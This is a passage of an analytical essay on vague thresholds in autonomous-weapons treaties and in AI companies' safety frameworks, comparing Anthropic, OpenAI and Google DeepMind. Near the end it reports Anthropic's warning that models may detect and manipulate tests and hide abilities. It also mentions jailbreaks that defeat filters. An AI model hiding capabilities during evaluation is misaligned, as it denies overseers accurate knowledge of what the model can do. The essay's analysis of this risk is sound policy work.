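A week after the order, Gallego (2026), a US senator, wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, about the risks of a hurried rewrite. Gallego asked how the department would protect troops and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise human judgement. A yearly review could improve the rule, since engineers learn quickly how these weapons fail. It also gives the department a regular chance to adjust the standard to match whatever it has fielded since the last one.

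Congress may take part of that decision away from the department. On 10 June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The draft would make the phrase more specific by requiring that operators be able to supervise a weapon, stop it and take manual control, and that the weapon record how it selected its targets. The department would also have to collect data on failures and near misses.

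The committee wanted more autonomous weapons as well as more rules for them, and it urged the department to "maximize uses" of the technology. It assigned the Pentagon's operational testing office, whose budget the department had proposed to cut by two-thirds, to check that the weapons work.

The armed forces are going ahead without either text. On 30 September Hegseth announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under one headquarters. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command should reach initial capability by 1 October 2027. The Geneva group has until the end of 2028 to work out an instrument. If both keep to schedule, the command will have had over a year to set its own routines before governments decide what to do with the group's text.

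### The dispute with Anthropic and the contract with OpenAI

In January 2026 the Pentagon decided that companies supplying it with AI models must accept "any lawful use" of them. Anthropic refused contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for mass surveillance within the United States. In February and March the Pentagon responded with what the Arms Control Association calls "unprecedented coercive actions". It blacklisted the company as a supply-chain risk, according to Briefly's news summary *OpenAI shares its contract language and 'red lines'*.

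The two sides disagreed about who should decide which uses to allow. Anthropic wanted to keep a limit that applied even where the law allowed the use. A reasonable objection is that voters can remove a government but not a software company's management, and that officers would struggle to plan an operation that a supplier could veto. Trump invoked the same idea in his June memorandum, which refers to safeguarding the "constitutional chain of command". But "any lawful use" is a loose limit, because governments have failed for thirteen years to agree on a binding rule in this field.

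OpenAI reached its own agreement shortly after the department blacklisted Anthropic. The company said it had kept its "red lines" against autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and that its agreement had more guardrails than any earlier one for classified work. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* quotes a clause that lets the department use the system for all lawful purposes. The clause bars the department from using it to "independently direct autonomous weapons" only "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control".

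The clause therefore requires only the level of human control that other rules already require. Suppose the army wanted an OpenAI model to direct the loitering munition against any armoured vehicle in its square. The munition would be an autonomous weapon under the directive, which requires approval from senior officials and a design that allows appropriate levels of human judgement. No treaty specifically requires human control over it. If the officials approved the weapon, the department could argue that no policy required human control in this case and that the clause did not apply.

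OpenAI could reply that the general law of war requires human control, or that "human judgment" means the same thing. Both arguments are reasonable, but they reopen the dispute that governments failed to settle in Geneva. In March the United States had tried to replace "human control" there with "good faith human judgement and care", which suggests that it does not consider the two equivalent.

The clause is also vulnerable to changes in policy. OpenAI maintained that the contract locks in current law on autonomous weapons. Howard and Versweyveld (2026), in *Can a Contract Freeze the Law on Autonomous Weapons?*, argue from the published wording and Supreme Court precedent that it does not. The contract's next sentence supports OpenAI's reading because it cites Directive 3000.09 by its January 2023 date, so a court might conclude that the parties meant the 2023 text. But even that text does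 not require a person to control each attack, so freezing it would protect less than it seems to. If the clause instead follows current policy, the department can change what it has promised by rewriting its own directive, and Trump ordered a rewrite about three months later.

OpenAI's technical arrangements may restrain the department more than the clause does. The company provides its models only through the cloud and does not install them on devices such as drones, so a munition that lost its radio link could not use them. OpenAI also runs its own classifiers, programs that look for forbidden uses, and keeps the right to update them. A cloud model could still recommend targets to a headquarters, but these arrangements give the company a way to check some uses for itself.

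The June memorandum may weaken that check. It tells national security agencies to ensure that no company can "prevent use of, disable or degrade" an AI system that troops depend on, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. If the department applies this to OpenAI, the company's classifiers might still detect a forbidden use, but OpenAI would have less power to stop it.

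## How other agreements settled a disputed term

OpenAI's contract relies on the words "human control", which no treaty on autonomous weapons defines. Diplomats have dealt with such terms in several ways. The CCW's protocol on blinding laser weapons uses an eye-chart score to define "permanent blindness", and other treaties use lists, side notes or inspectors. These methods differ mainly in who decides what the term means, and when.

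### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, while "reasonable care" is a standard. The legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguishes the two by whether the law is given its content before or after people act (Kaplow 1992, *Rules Versus Standards*). Lawmakers who set a speed limit decide once, for everyone, how fast is too fast. Under a standard, drivers have to guess, and a court decides after each accident. A rule therefore takes more work to write than a standard but less to apply.

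Suppose a rule takes 1,000 hours of expert work to write and 2 hours to apply to each case. A standard takes 100 hours to write but 20 hours to apply to each case, because people have to gather evidence and argue about how it applies. For *n* cases, the rule takes 1,000 + 2*n* hours and the standard takes 100 + 20*n*. The totals are equal at 50 cases.

| Cases | Hours under the rule | Hours under the standard |
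|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,020 | 300 |
| 50 | 1,100 | 1,100 |
| 500 | 2,000 | 10,100 |

The result is different if the technology changes quickly. If lawmakers had to rewrite the rule from scratch after every 30 cases, each batch of 30 would take 1,060 hours under the rule and 600 under the standard, plus a one-time 100 hours to write the standard. The standard would take less total time however many cases came up.

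Armies launch loitering munitions far more than 50 times, which seems to favor a rule limiting how long each one may search. But any single limit would suit some attacks badly, since one hour is too long over a busy road and may be needlessly short over an empty desert.

The calculation also assumes that somebody spends 20 hours on each case under the standard. A court does this in negligence law, after hearing both sides. If each party judges itself, applying the standard takes almost no work, and two armies can reach opposite conclusions about the same weapon. A standard needs a judge the parties trust, and most weapons treaties don't have one.

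### A number: blinding lasers

In 1986, Sweden and Switzerland proposed that a Red Cross conference declare it illegal to use laser weapons against people. Most governments thought such weapons were science fiction, according to *New Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons* (Doswald-Beck, 1996), by an ICRC lawyer who took part in the later negotiations. In October 1995, the CCW parties adopted a protocol against these weapons under the same consensus rule that now governs the talks on autonomous weapons.

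The protocol bans lasers designed to cause "permanent blindness", which it defines as an irreversible loss of vision that is "seriously disabling". It defines serious disability as visual acuity below 20/200 using both eyes, which means the person cannot see at 20 feet what someone with normal sight sees at 200.

The United States wanted a visual acuity figure so that people could tell whether anyone had broken the protocol, and it proposed 20/400. Austria pointed to a World Health Organization classification that used 20/200. The ICRC then brought in Professor Marshall, a specialist in laser injuries, who told delegates that acuity was the wrong measure. Acuity mainly records how blurred a person's vision is, which suits cataracts, but a laser destroys parts of the retina. Marshall recommended describing what the victim could no longer do. A few delegations still insisted on a figure, and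 one said its weapons designers needed it. The final text has both a description and a figure.

The eye chart does not measure peripheral vision, so a soldier left with a narrow tunnel of clear sight might not count as blind. On the face of the text, a soldier who had lost the sight of one eye would not count either. Delegates knew the scale was a poor fit but kept it because it was the only internationally recognized one. A law runs a similar risk when it uses the computing power behind an AI model to gauge how dangerous the model is.

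Delegates found it harder to agree on the phrase "specifically designed". Armies use lasers to measure distances and mark targets, and some devices can damage both sensors and eyes. The United States said "specifically" covered a weapon even if blinding was only one of its functions. France understood the word to mean "exclusively", and Britain preferred "primarily". The ICRC urged delegates to write the American meaning into the text, and they did so after consulting their governments. The ban covers lasers designed to blind "as their sole combat function or as one of their combat functions". By contrast, the chair's explanation of "specific group of targets" in the autonomous weapons talks appears only in the meeting record.

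The definition probably did less to secure the protocol than a change in US policy. In January 1995 the United States was the only delegation that opposed any protocol. A Human Rights Watch report that May and pressure from members of Congress led the Pentagon to review its position. On 1 September the defence secretary, William Perry, announced support for a ban on lasers "specifically designed" to blind, and the protocol's wording follows that announcement closely. In October the Pentagon cancelled a rifle-mounted laser that could blind people up to a kilometre away.

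The protocol gives no one the authority to settle disputes over its meaning. Austria proposed that states should consult each other about problems of interpretation, and India strongly supported this, but delegates ran out of time. Ten states wanted the protocol to ban production as well, but four states objected that this would require verification, and the ban was not adopted.

### A list of exclusions: cluster munitions

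A cluster munition opens in the air and scatters smaller bombs, some of which fail to explode and kill people long afterwards. In February 2007 governments meeting in Oslo promised to ban the ones that cause "unacceptable harm to civilians", a threshold term as open as "meaningful". The *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2008) turned this into a definition. It covers munitions that release explosive submunitions weighing less than 20 kilograms each, and has a few exemptions. The main one is for a weapon with all of these features:

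- it contains fewer than ten submunitions
- each submunition weighs more than 4 kilograms
- each is designed to detect and attack a single object
- each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism
- each has an electronic feature that deactivates it

A shell with two 6-kilogram submunitions and all the required electronics is legal, but the same shell with twelve submunitions is not. An inspector could settle most cases by checking the technical drawings and weighing the submunitions.

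The exemption from the ban on cluster munitions was meant for weapons like the sensor-fused shell that Article 36 described to delegates in 2013. Such a shell finds its own target, which helps it qualify because it is less likely to scatter explosives over a whole area. The same ability makes it a difficult case in the talks on autonomous weapons.

China's 2022 proposal would have banned only weapons that had all five of its listed characteristics, whereas the cluster munitions ban exempts weapons that have all five of its own. Adding a sixth characteristic to each list would therefore narrow China's ban and widen the cluster munitions ban.

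Manufacturers can design a weapon to stay just inside a list like this, for instance with nine submunitions of 4.1 kilograms each. The list also requires a self-destruction mechanism but sets no maximum failure rate, so a weapon with an unreliable mechanism might qualify. The text does say that the exemption is meant to avoid indiscriminate effects and unexploded remnants, which should help anyone interpreting it. When the convention requires a decision on an individual case, such as a party's request for more time to destroy its stockpile, the parties decide by majority vote.

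### An agreed side note: environmental warfare

A 1976 treaty known as ENMOD prohibits hostile uses of environmental modification, such as setting off an earthquake, that have "widespread, long-lasting or severe effects". During the negotiations several delegations asked what those words meant. The American delegate suggested thresholds, and the negotiating committee wrote similar ones into separate "Understandings", which the United Nations' *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* (1987) reprints. "Widespread" means an area of several hundred square kilometres. "Long-lasting" means a period of months, or about a season. "Severe" is defined only loosely, as serious or significant disruption or harm to human life, resources or other assets.

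A side note lets negotiators clarify a treaty without reopening its text, and can also help a doubtful government join. Argentina said in 1976 that it could not accept the draft or the understandings on the draft's two main articles. In 1987 it joined, and declared that it would interpret the three terms according to the understandings.

But the legal status of the understandings is unclear. The ICRC (2026) says they are "not part of the ENMOD Convention". UNODA's *Convention on the Prohibition of Military or Any Other Hostile Use* calls them "an integral part" of the convention, then says in the next sentence that they are not incorporated into it. Jarose's *A Sleeping Giant* (2024) argues that lawyers should probably treat them as an instrument related to the treaty, which would give them more weight than ordinary negotiating records.

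The understandings also specify that the definitions apply only to ENMOD. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions uses nearly the same words, prohibiting methods of warfare that cause "widespread, long-term and severe damage" to the environment. Jarose reports that "long-term" there means a decade or more, compared with about a season under ENMOD. Because the protocol joins the terms with "and", the damage has to meet all three tests, whereas under ENMOD one is enough.

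The understandings have hardly been tested. Armies never developed weapons that cause earthquakes or cyclones, and critics have called the treaty a "toothless tiger". States have relied on the negotiating records to conclude that widespread use of herbicides could violate the treaty, but enforcement depends on the UN Security Council, where five major powers have a veto. According to UNODA, the parties tried to clarify or remove the three terms at review conferences but could not reach consensus. The last conference was in 1992, and when the UN later asked the parties whether they wanted another, fewer than ten said yes.

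### A test of purpose with inspectors: chemical weapons

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1993, defines a chemical weapon by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless its owner intends it for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or protection against gas, and holds only types and quantities that fit that purpose. A simple list of forbidden chemicals would have had to either ban chlorine, which disinfects drinking water, or permit it, even though it killed soldiers in the First World War.

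The reference to quantities makes intention easier to judge. A laboratory that tests gas masks might need a few grams of nerve agent, but it would not need several tonnes.

The convention also lists chemicals in schedules, which determine what factories must declare and where inspectors go but don't limit the ban. In 2018 attackers in the English city of Salisbury used a Novichok nerve agent that was not on any schedule. The ban covered it anyway, and the parties added Novichok agents to the schedules the following year. The convention therefore combines a rule that is easy to apply (the schedules) with a standard that covers chemicals the drafters did not foresee (the purpose test).

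A permanent organisation in The Hague, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), makes the standard workable. It has its own inspectors and an executive council of 41 governments, which can decide matters of substance by a two-thirds majority. Any party can demand a short-notice inspection of another, and the council can stop it only if three-quarters of its members vote against it within 12 hours. Blocking an inspection therefore takes 31 votes, whereas a single government can block a decision in the CCW. Governments have been reluctant to use this power, and none requested such an inspection in the convention's first 25 years.

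The most disputed term in the Chemical Weapons Convention was "law enforcement", one of the purposes for which it permits toxic chemicals. In 2002 Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre where gunmen were holding hostages, and more than 100 hostages died. Governments argued for years about whether the exemption covered chemicals like this. In 2021 the parties voted that it does not cover spraying them into the air. The decision took 19 years and Russia opposed it, but the convention had a body with the authority to make it.

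A body that judges compliance cannot force a party to comply. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, and OPCW investigators later found that its air force had kept dropping chlorine. The other parties responded by suspending Syria's voting rights.

### Leaving the consensus forum

In 1996 the CCW parties tightened their restrictions on landmines but did not ban them. Canada invited the governments that wanted a ban to negotiate one elsewhere, and they finished it the next year. Norway did the same for cluster munitions after a CCW review conference in 2006 did not agree to negotiate a ban, and its separate process produced the treaty of May 2008. The CCW parties spent nearly seven weeks of 2008 negotiating over cluster munitions but could not agree on a text.

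The two groups dealt with the same weapon in the same year, so the difficulty of defining a cluster munition can't explain why only one succeeded. But the groups differed in both membership and voting rules, and the comparison does not show which difference mattered more.

Human Rights Watch wants governments to do the same for autonomous weapons. Its *An Agenda for Action* (2022) credits the earlier processes with a shared purpose, majority voting, firm deadlines and wide participation. It contrasts them with the CCW session of March 2022, where Russia's refusal to accept the agenda used up two of the five days. The UN General Assembly is another possible forum. According to Stop Killer Robots, 130 countries had expressed support for a binding instrument by August 2026, one more than needed for a two-thirds majority of all 193 UN members. But a government can support a treaty in principle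 and still vote against negotiating it outside the CCW.

The main argument for staying is that the important military powers would not follow. The United States, Russia, China, India, Pakistan and Israel have joined neither the landmine treaty nor the cluster munitions treaty. Supporters answer that a treaty also influences states that have not joined it. Human Rights Watch (2021) pointed out that the United States had carried out only one cluster munition strike since governments adopted the 2008 treaty.

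That argument looks weaker now. Russia and Ukraine, both outside the cluster munitions treaty, have used cluster munitions since 2022, and in 2023 the United States began supplying them to Ukraine. States outside a treaty can also lead members to leave it. Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, had left the landmine treaty by early 2026, and Lithuania has also left the cluster munitions treaty.

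Still, the landmine treaty led most of its members to destroy their stockpiles, and most of them remain in it. Governments that leave the consensus forum tend to get a strict rule that covers many of them, instead of the weak rule for all, or no rule, that the forum tends to produce. The better choice depends on who is likely to use the weapon. A treaty without the major powers would do little about the most advanced autonomous weapons, but it could do more about loitering munitions, which are cheap enough for many smaller armies. Governments can also do both, as they did when the two cluster munitions negotiations ran at the same time.

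### The unfinished convention on terrorism

The UN General Assembly set up a committee on terrorism treaties in December 1996, and it first met in the spring of 1997. Its first task was a convention against terrorist bombings, according to Human Rights Voices' *Unofficial Transcript* of a later meeting. Governments finished it within the year and later agreed on treaties against terrorist financing and nuclear terrorism. They wrote all three by describing particular acts, without first agreeing on a general definition of terrorism.

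The comprehensive anti-terrorism convention, which needs a general definition, is still a draft. The United Nations' *Although Comprehensive Anti-Terrorism Convention Still Eludes Agreement* (2013) reports that the chair urged delegates to consider whether the remaining issues were "insurmountable". The United Nations' *Sixth Committee (Legal)* (2026) reports that the Assembly recommended another working group for the autumn 2026 session, "with a view to finalizing the process".

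The encyclopedia article *Comprehensive Convention on International Terrorism* explains that the main disputes over the convention are about the definition of terrorism and draft Article 18, which determines what the convention leaves out. One version of Article 18 excludes the activities of "armed forces" during an armed conflict. A rival version excludes those of "the parties" to the conflict, including under foreign occupation, which could also exempt armed groups fighting an occupying army.

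Governments disagree about which people the convention should apply to, so no number or side note would settle the dispute. Governments that want search limits of one hour and three hours can agree on two, but there is no midpoint between treating a particular armed group as terrorists and exempting it.

The consensus rule is also only part of the explanation, since the General Assembly can vote. Its legal committee prefers consensus, with good reason in the case of a terrorism convention. Such a convention depends on countries extraditing or prosecuting each other's suspects, so it would be of limited use if the governments that disagreed stayed out.

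### What the successful agreements have in common

In several of the successful cases, governments agreed on what they wanted to ban before they agreed on the definition. Perry announced the new American policy five weeks before delegates saw the final wording on lasers. Governments made their promise in Oslo 15 months before they had the list of exclusions. The United States and the Soviet Union submitted identical drafts of ENMOD about eight months before the American delegate proposed thresholds for its key terms. China wants governments to agree on a definition of autonomous weapons before they agree on what to ban.

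Most of the definitions also rely on things an outsider can count, weigh or measure, even if the measure is a poor one. The Chemical Weapons Convention relies more on judgement, and it has inspectors and a council to make those judgements. The strongest opponents either had changed their minds, as the United States did on lasers, or were absent when the others wrote the rule.

These examples probably make disputed terms look easier to settle than they are, because they come from treaties that governments finished. If a dispute ends a negotiation in its first year, there is no text to study. Some of the bans also required governments to give up little, because few armies had blinding lasers and none could cause an earthquake. Autonomous weapons are already in service, and governments are spending heavily on more of them. The treaties offer tested ways to write a definition once governments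 want one, but they are poor evidence that a better definition would make an unwilling government negotiate.

### The Red Cross proposal for autonomous weapons

In August 2026, just before the last drafting session in Geneva, the ICRC tried to replace part of the open standard with rules. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) endorsed the draft as a basis for negotiations and proposed two additions.

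The first was a ban on autonomous weapons triggered by a person's "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile represents a person. The quoted phrase comes from the law on landmines, and the *Convention on Cluster Munitions* uses it to define a mine. The ICRC found it hard to imagine a realistic battle in which such a weapon would not risk attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or surrendering. It also worried that police forces, criminals and terrorists would acquire them.

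The second addition would have limited autonomous weapons to attacking "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. Other objects become lawful targets only because of how an army uses them. A civilian bus that has carried soldiers may be carrying civilians again by the time the weapon finds it. Earlier versions of the rolling text had included this limit, and the ICRC wanted it back.

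Under these rules, the loitering munition could still search its 10-kilometre square for tanks, because the target profile is that of a vehicle, even though tanks have people inside. The munition could not search for infantry, or for civilian lorries that an army had borrowed. A pickup truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is a harder case, because people could disagree about whether it is military by nature or only by use.

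The proposal sets no numerical limit on how long or how widely a weapon may search, and it creates no standing body to judge whether a state has complied. Each government would therefore decide for itself how much human control is enough. But outsiders could check compliance with a rule about targets more easily than with a requirement for human control. For instance, investigators who recovered an intact munition might be able to establish whether its software searches for human figures.

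The ICRC also asked for negotiations on a binding instrument in 2027, but the November conference did not agree to them. On 3 December, less than two weeks after the conference ended, the ICRC's *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026) renewed the call for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people.

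## Undefined terms in AI companies' safety commitments

In Geneva, 128 governments must accept a threshold term before a rule containing it can bind anyone. AI companies promised first, in May 2024, to respect limits on dangerous AI, and each company then wrote its own definition of those limits.

### The Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, xAI, Samsung and China's Zhipu AI, made promises at the Seoul summit. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company's framework was to explain when severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated", would be "deemed intolerable", according to a UK government press release.

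Three terms in that sentence are undefined. "Severe" determines which risks the promise covers. The commitments don't specify how many deaths or how much damage would make a risk severe, so each company chooses its own list of dangers.

The commitments draw the line at risks "deemed intolerable" without specifying who decides what is intolerable. According to a summary by the law firm Freshfields, the company decides. Companies take advice on their thresholds from "trusted actors", including their home governments "as appropriate", but nobody else has to approve them.

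"Adequately mitigated" depends on the line. A safeguard is adequate if it brings the risk back below the threshold that the company has set.

The companies also promised to "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep its risks below their thresholds. A company can keep this promise either by holding back a dangerous model or by setting the threshold high enough that the model doesn't reach it.

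Leaving the terms open was reasonable in 2024, because nobody had much experience of testing for these dangers and a common numerical threshold would have been a guess. The companies also had to explain publicly how they chose their own thresholds, which at least gave outsiders something to criticise.

### Three frameworks compared

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is in its ninth version since 2023. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is in its second, and Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is in its fourth. All three have a threshold for help with biological or chemical weapons, which makes them easy to compare.

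| | Anthropic (version 3.4, July 2026) | OpenAI (version 2, April 2025) | Google DeepMind (version 3.1, April 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold | AI that can "significantly help individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds" make and use such weapons | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables novices to create known threats | Help for attackers with low or medium resources, causing "additional expected harm at severe scale" (wording of version 3.0) |
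| Test for reaching it | None fixed in advance; staff weigh test results and other evidence | Automated tests, then closer study by experts | "Early-warning" tests, then an overall assessment |
| Standard for safeguards | At least as strong as the company's 2025 protections | They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm | The remaining risk must be acceptable to Google |
| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leaders, advised by an internal safety group | Google's internal governance bodies |
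| How the policy changes | The board approves changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Company leaders decide, again on the safety group's advice | Google issues a new version |

Each threshold contains an undefined term. OpenAI's uses "meaningful", as "meaningful human control" did, but is clearer about what to measure. It compares what a novice can do using the model with what the same novice could do using the tools available in 2021.

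The framework still doesn't specify how large the difference has to be. Suppose 10 per cent of novices complete a difficult laboratory task with the 2021 tools and 15 per cent complete it with the model. An OpenAI official could argue that the difference is "meaningful" because the model raised the success rate by half, or that it isn't because the model helped only one extra novice in twenty.

OpenAI's framework defines "severe" harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Anthropic chose to use "catastrophic risk" in its "plain meaning" and leave legal definitions to separate documents.

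People inside the company make the decision in all three cases. Anthropic makes one of its own staff, the Responsible Scaling Officer, responsible for "making judgment calls on policy interpretation and application". *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* credits the latest version of that framework with real improvements, but finds that it still relies on internal judgement with little outside accountability.

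These insiders face some checks. Anthropic shares its unredacted risk reports, which set out how dangerous it thinks its models are, with at least 200 employees. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company, can demand an outside review of a report. The reviewers may publish their disagreements but cannot overrule the company. About once a year, another outside firm checks whether Anthropic followed its own procedures. That firm could find that the chief executive failed to sign a report, but it does not judge whether the threshold was set at the right level.

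### What happens when a competitor goes ahead

If one company releases a model that helps novices make a pathogen and has no filters, a rival's filters prevent less harm, because an attacker can use the unfiltered model. All three companies acknowledge this problem in their policies.

OpenAI may "adjust" its requirements if a competitor releases a "high-risk" system without similar protections, according to the news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025). OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets conditions for doing so. The company would first confirm that the risks in the world had really changed and announce the adjustment publicly. It would also have to conclude that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the competitor's.

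The second version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, from February 2025, was less specific. It described some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry, and the company's own adoption of them could depend on whether other developers adopted them too.

Anthropic's clauses are the most detailed, and two require it to delay a model. Both apply to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate AI research. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have such a model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has "strong evidence" that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its safeguards are at least as good as theirs.

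Neither clause covers the case where several companies are close together and at least one of them is careless. Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations but does not promise to. If Anthropic went ahead mainly because other companies' models posed similar risks anyway, it would have to explain the comparison in its risk report, and its board and the trust would have to approve the report.

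The duty to delay begins only with clear or strong evidence. Companies know little about each other's unreleased models, and Anthropic concedes that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in. When it lacks that information, the duty tends not to apply.

There is a serious argument for these clauses. If the most careful company stops while the others continue, the careless ones set the pace of development, and the world may be no safer. But every company can make this argument about every other. In Geneva one government can block a new rule, whereas under these clauses one careless developer can lead its competitors to loosen rules they have already adopted.

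### The decision to activate ASL-3

In May 2025 Anthropic had to apply its threshold to its new model Claude Opus 4. The policy at the time grouped safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2. ASL-3 was for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

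Anthropic had changed the burden of proof the previous October. Its testers had relied on tests specified in advance, but now they needed an "affirmative case" that a model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold, according to the changelog in Anthropic's current policy.

The company could not make that case for Opus 4. In one small trial, people drafted plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with ordinary internet access scored 25 per cent on average, while those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 per cent, about two and a half times as much. A good plan is still far from a working weapon, but nobody can run an experiment in which people try to build one, so the company had to infer from tests like this how much the model would help an attacker.

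On 14 May, eight days before the launch, Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard. The only insiders the standard had not required protection against were those who were both highly sophisticated and working for a state. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) now also excluded sophisticated insiders working alone and all insiders whom a state had compromised. The company argued that the biological threat came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak (a prompt that defeats the filters) than through theft by one of the few employees capable of it. That argument is reasonable for biological weapons, but the company still changed the requirement shortly before it had to meet it.

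On 22 May Anthropic released Opus 4 with ASL-3 safeguards. It said it had not determined whether the model had crossed the threshold for those safeguards, but could no longer clearly rule this out, though it had done so for every earlier model. It ruled out the next threshold, and released a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, under ASL-2.

The new safeguards included classifiers that blocked a narrow set of requests about weapons. Anthropic also paid outsiders to find jailbreaks and added controls against model theft, such as limits on how much data could leave its systems. Under the policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer made the final decision.

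Those safeguards have since helped to define what counts as enough, because Anthropic's current policy promises classifiers "at least as robust" as the original ones. In air defence, decades of practice lowered the level of human control that people accepted as normal. Anthropic, by contrast, wrote its practice down as a minimum, which makes a later reduction easier to spot.

### What "cannot rule out" does to a vague line

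When the evidence is uncertain, the outcome depends partly on what the company must prove. Estimates by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, illustrate this uncertainty. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task that the model completes half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. In January, METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours.

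No company uses such a threshold, but suppose a policy required extra safeguards at a horizon of 8 hours.

| Model | Best estimate | Has it clearly reached 8 hours? | Can testers rule out 8 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | Below the line | No | No |
| Opus 4.6 | Above the line | No | No |

Neither model would need the safeguards if the duty began only once testers had shown that a model was over the threshold, but both would if it began as soon as testers could not rule this out. The burden of proof therefore determines whether each model needs safeguards, even though the best estimates put one model above the threshold and the other below it.

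If uncertainty stayed the same and progress continued at the pace METR estimates, a "cannot rule out" rule would apply the safeguards about a year earlier than a rule that required proof. The upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 is about 11 times the lower end, or roughly three and a half doublings, and METR puts the doubling time at about 3.6 months in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

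The phrase "cannot rule out" makes a vague threshold usable. Anthropic did not need to define "significantly help" precisely, because Opus 4 was too close to the threshold on any reasonable reading. Uncertainty was a reason for precaution in this case, whereas under the competitor clauses it is a reason against precaution.

OpenAI has used similar wording about a more dangerous capability level. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), it announced that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on test results from the previous few days and the opinions of experts. Under its framework, a model at the critical level needs safeguards during development as well as before release.

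But the phrase shifts the vagueness to how much evidence is enough to rule a danger out, which someone at the company has to decide. A company that tests carelessly, or doesn't try hard to bring out a model's abilities, will find it easier to rule dangers out. Once the tests can't rule out the danger for any new model, the threshold no longer separates one model from another, and the dispute shifts to whether the safeguards are adequate. A forum critique, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, complains that OpenAI's sections on safeguards set no level of assurance and so hardly amount to a commitment.

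Anthropic's precautions in 2025 also restricted its business only slightly. Its classifiers blocked a narrow set of requests that few customers make, and the company could still sell the model. The Opus 4 decision is therefore good evidence that a company will act on doubt when it can add safeguards and carry on, but much weaker evidence about what it would do if acting on doubt meant stopping.

### Why the tests are losing precision

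In November 2026, METR published work by Kinniment and colleagues whose full title includes the warning that capabilities relevant to AI research "are getting harder to measure". The best public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's new, harder tasks with checkable answers, a level at which measurement is difficult for several reasons.

One problem is a shortage of hard tasks. A test is most informative when a model passes some of its tasks and fails others. In February, METR (2026) reported that models had nearly exhausted even its expanded set and that it needed longer tasks. If only ten tasks are hard enough and a model passes five, the 95 per cent margin of error on its success rate is about 31 percentage points. With a hundred such tasks, it would be about 10 points. Long tasks are scarce because they take a lot of skilled labour to write and check.

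Human completion times also become a less reliable measure as tasks get longer. Ideally, someone would watch experts spend 40 hours on a task before rating it at 40 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, notes that the completion times for its longer tasks are more often guessed than measured. An error in those guesses changes the time horizon of every model that attempts the tasks.

Shared errors of this kind affect the ranking of models less than they affect estimates of each model's absolute capability. If a guess is too high, it is too high for all the models, and testers can still tell which model is better. But a capability threshold is an absolute level. A company may therefore be confident that its new model is more capable than the last one and still be unable to tell whether either has reached the threshold.

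Some abilities are hard to score. A computer can check whether a program runs, but people have to judge whether a research idea is good. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These results suggest that models are still some way from replacing researchers, but they rest on people's opinions about a few kinds of task, and such tests are hard to repeat consistently for each new model.

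The model may also behave differently during a test. Anthropic warns that AI "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing". If a model hides an ability, its test score will be too low, and more tests of the same kind would not correct the error.

More precise wording cannot fix any of these problems unless the measurements are nearly as precise. If OpenAI defined "meaningful" assistance as a 20-point rise in novices' success rate, it would still need a trial large enough to distinguish a 20-point rise from a 10-point one, on tasks that resemble what an attacker would do.

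### Clarification and dilution between versions

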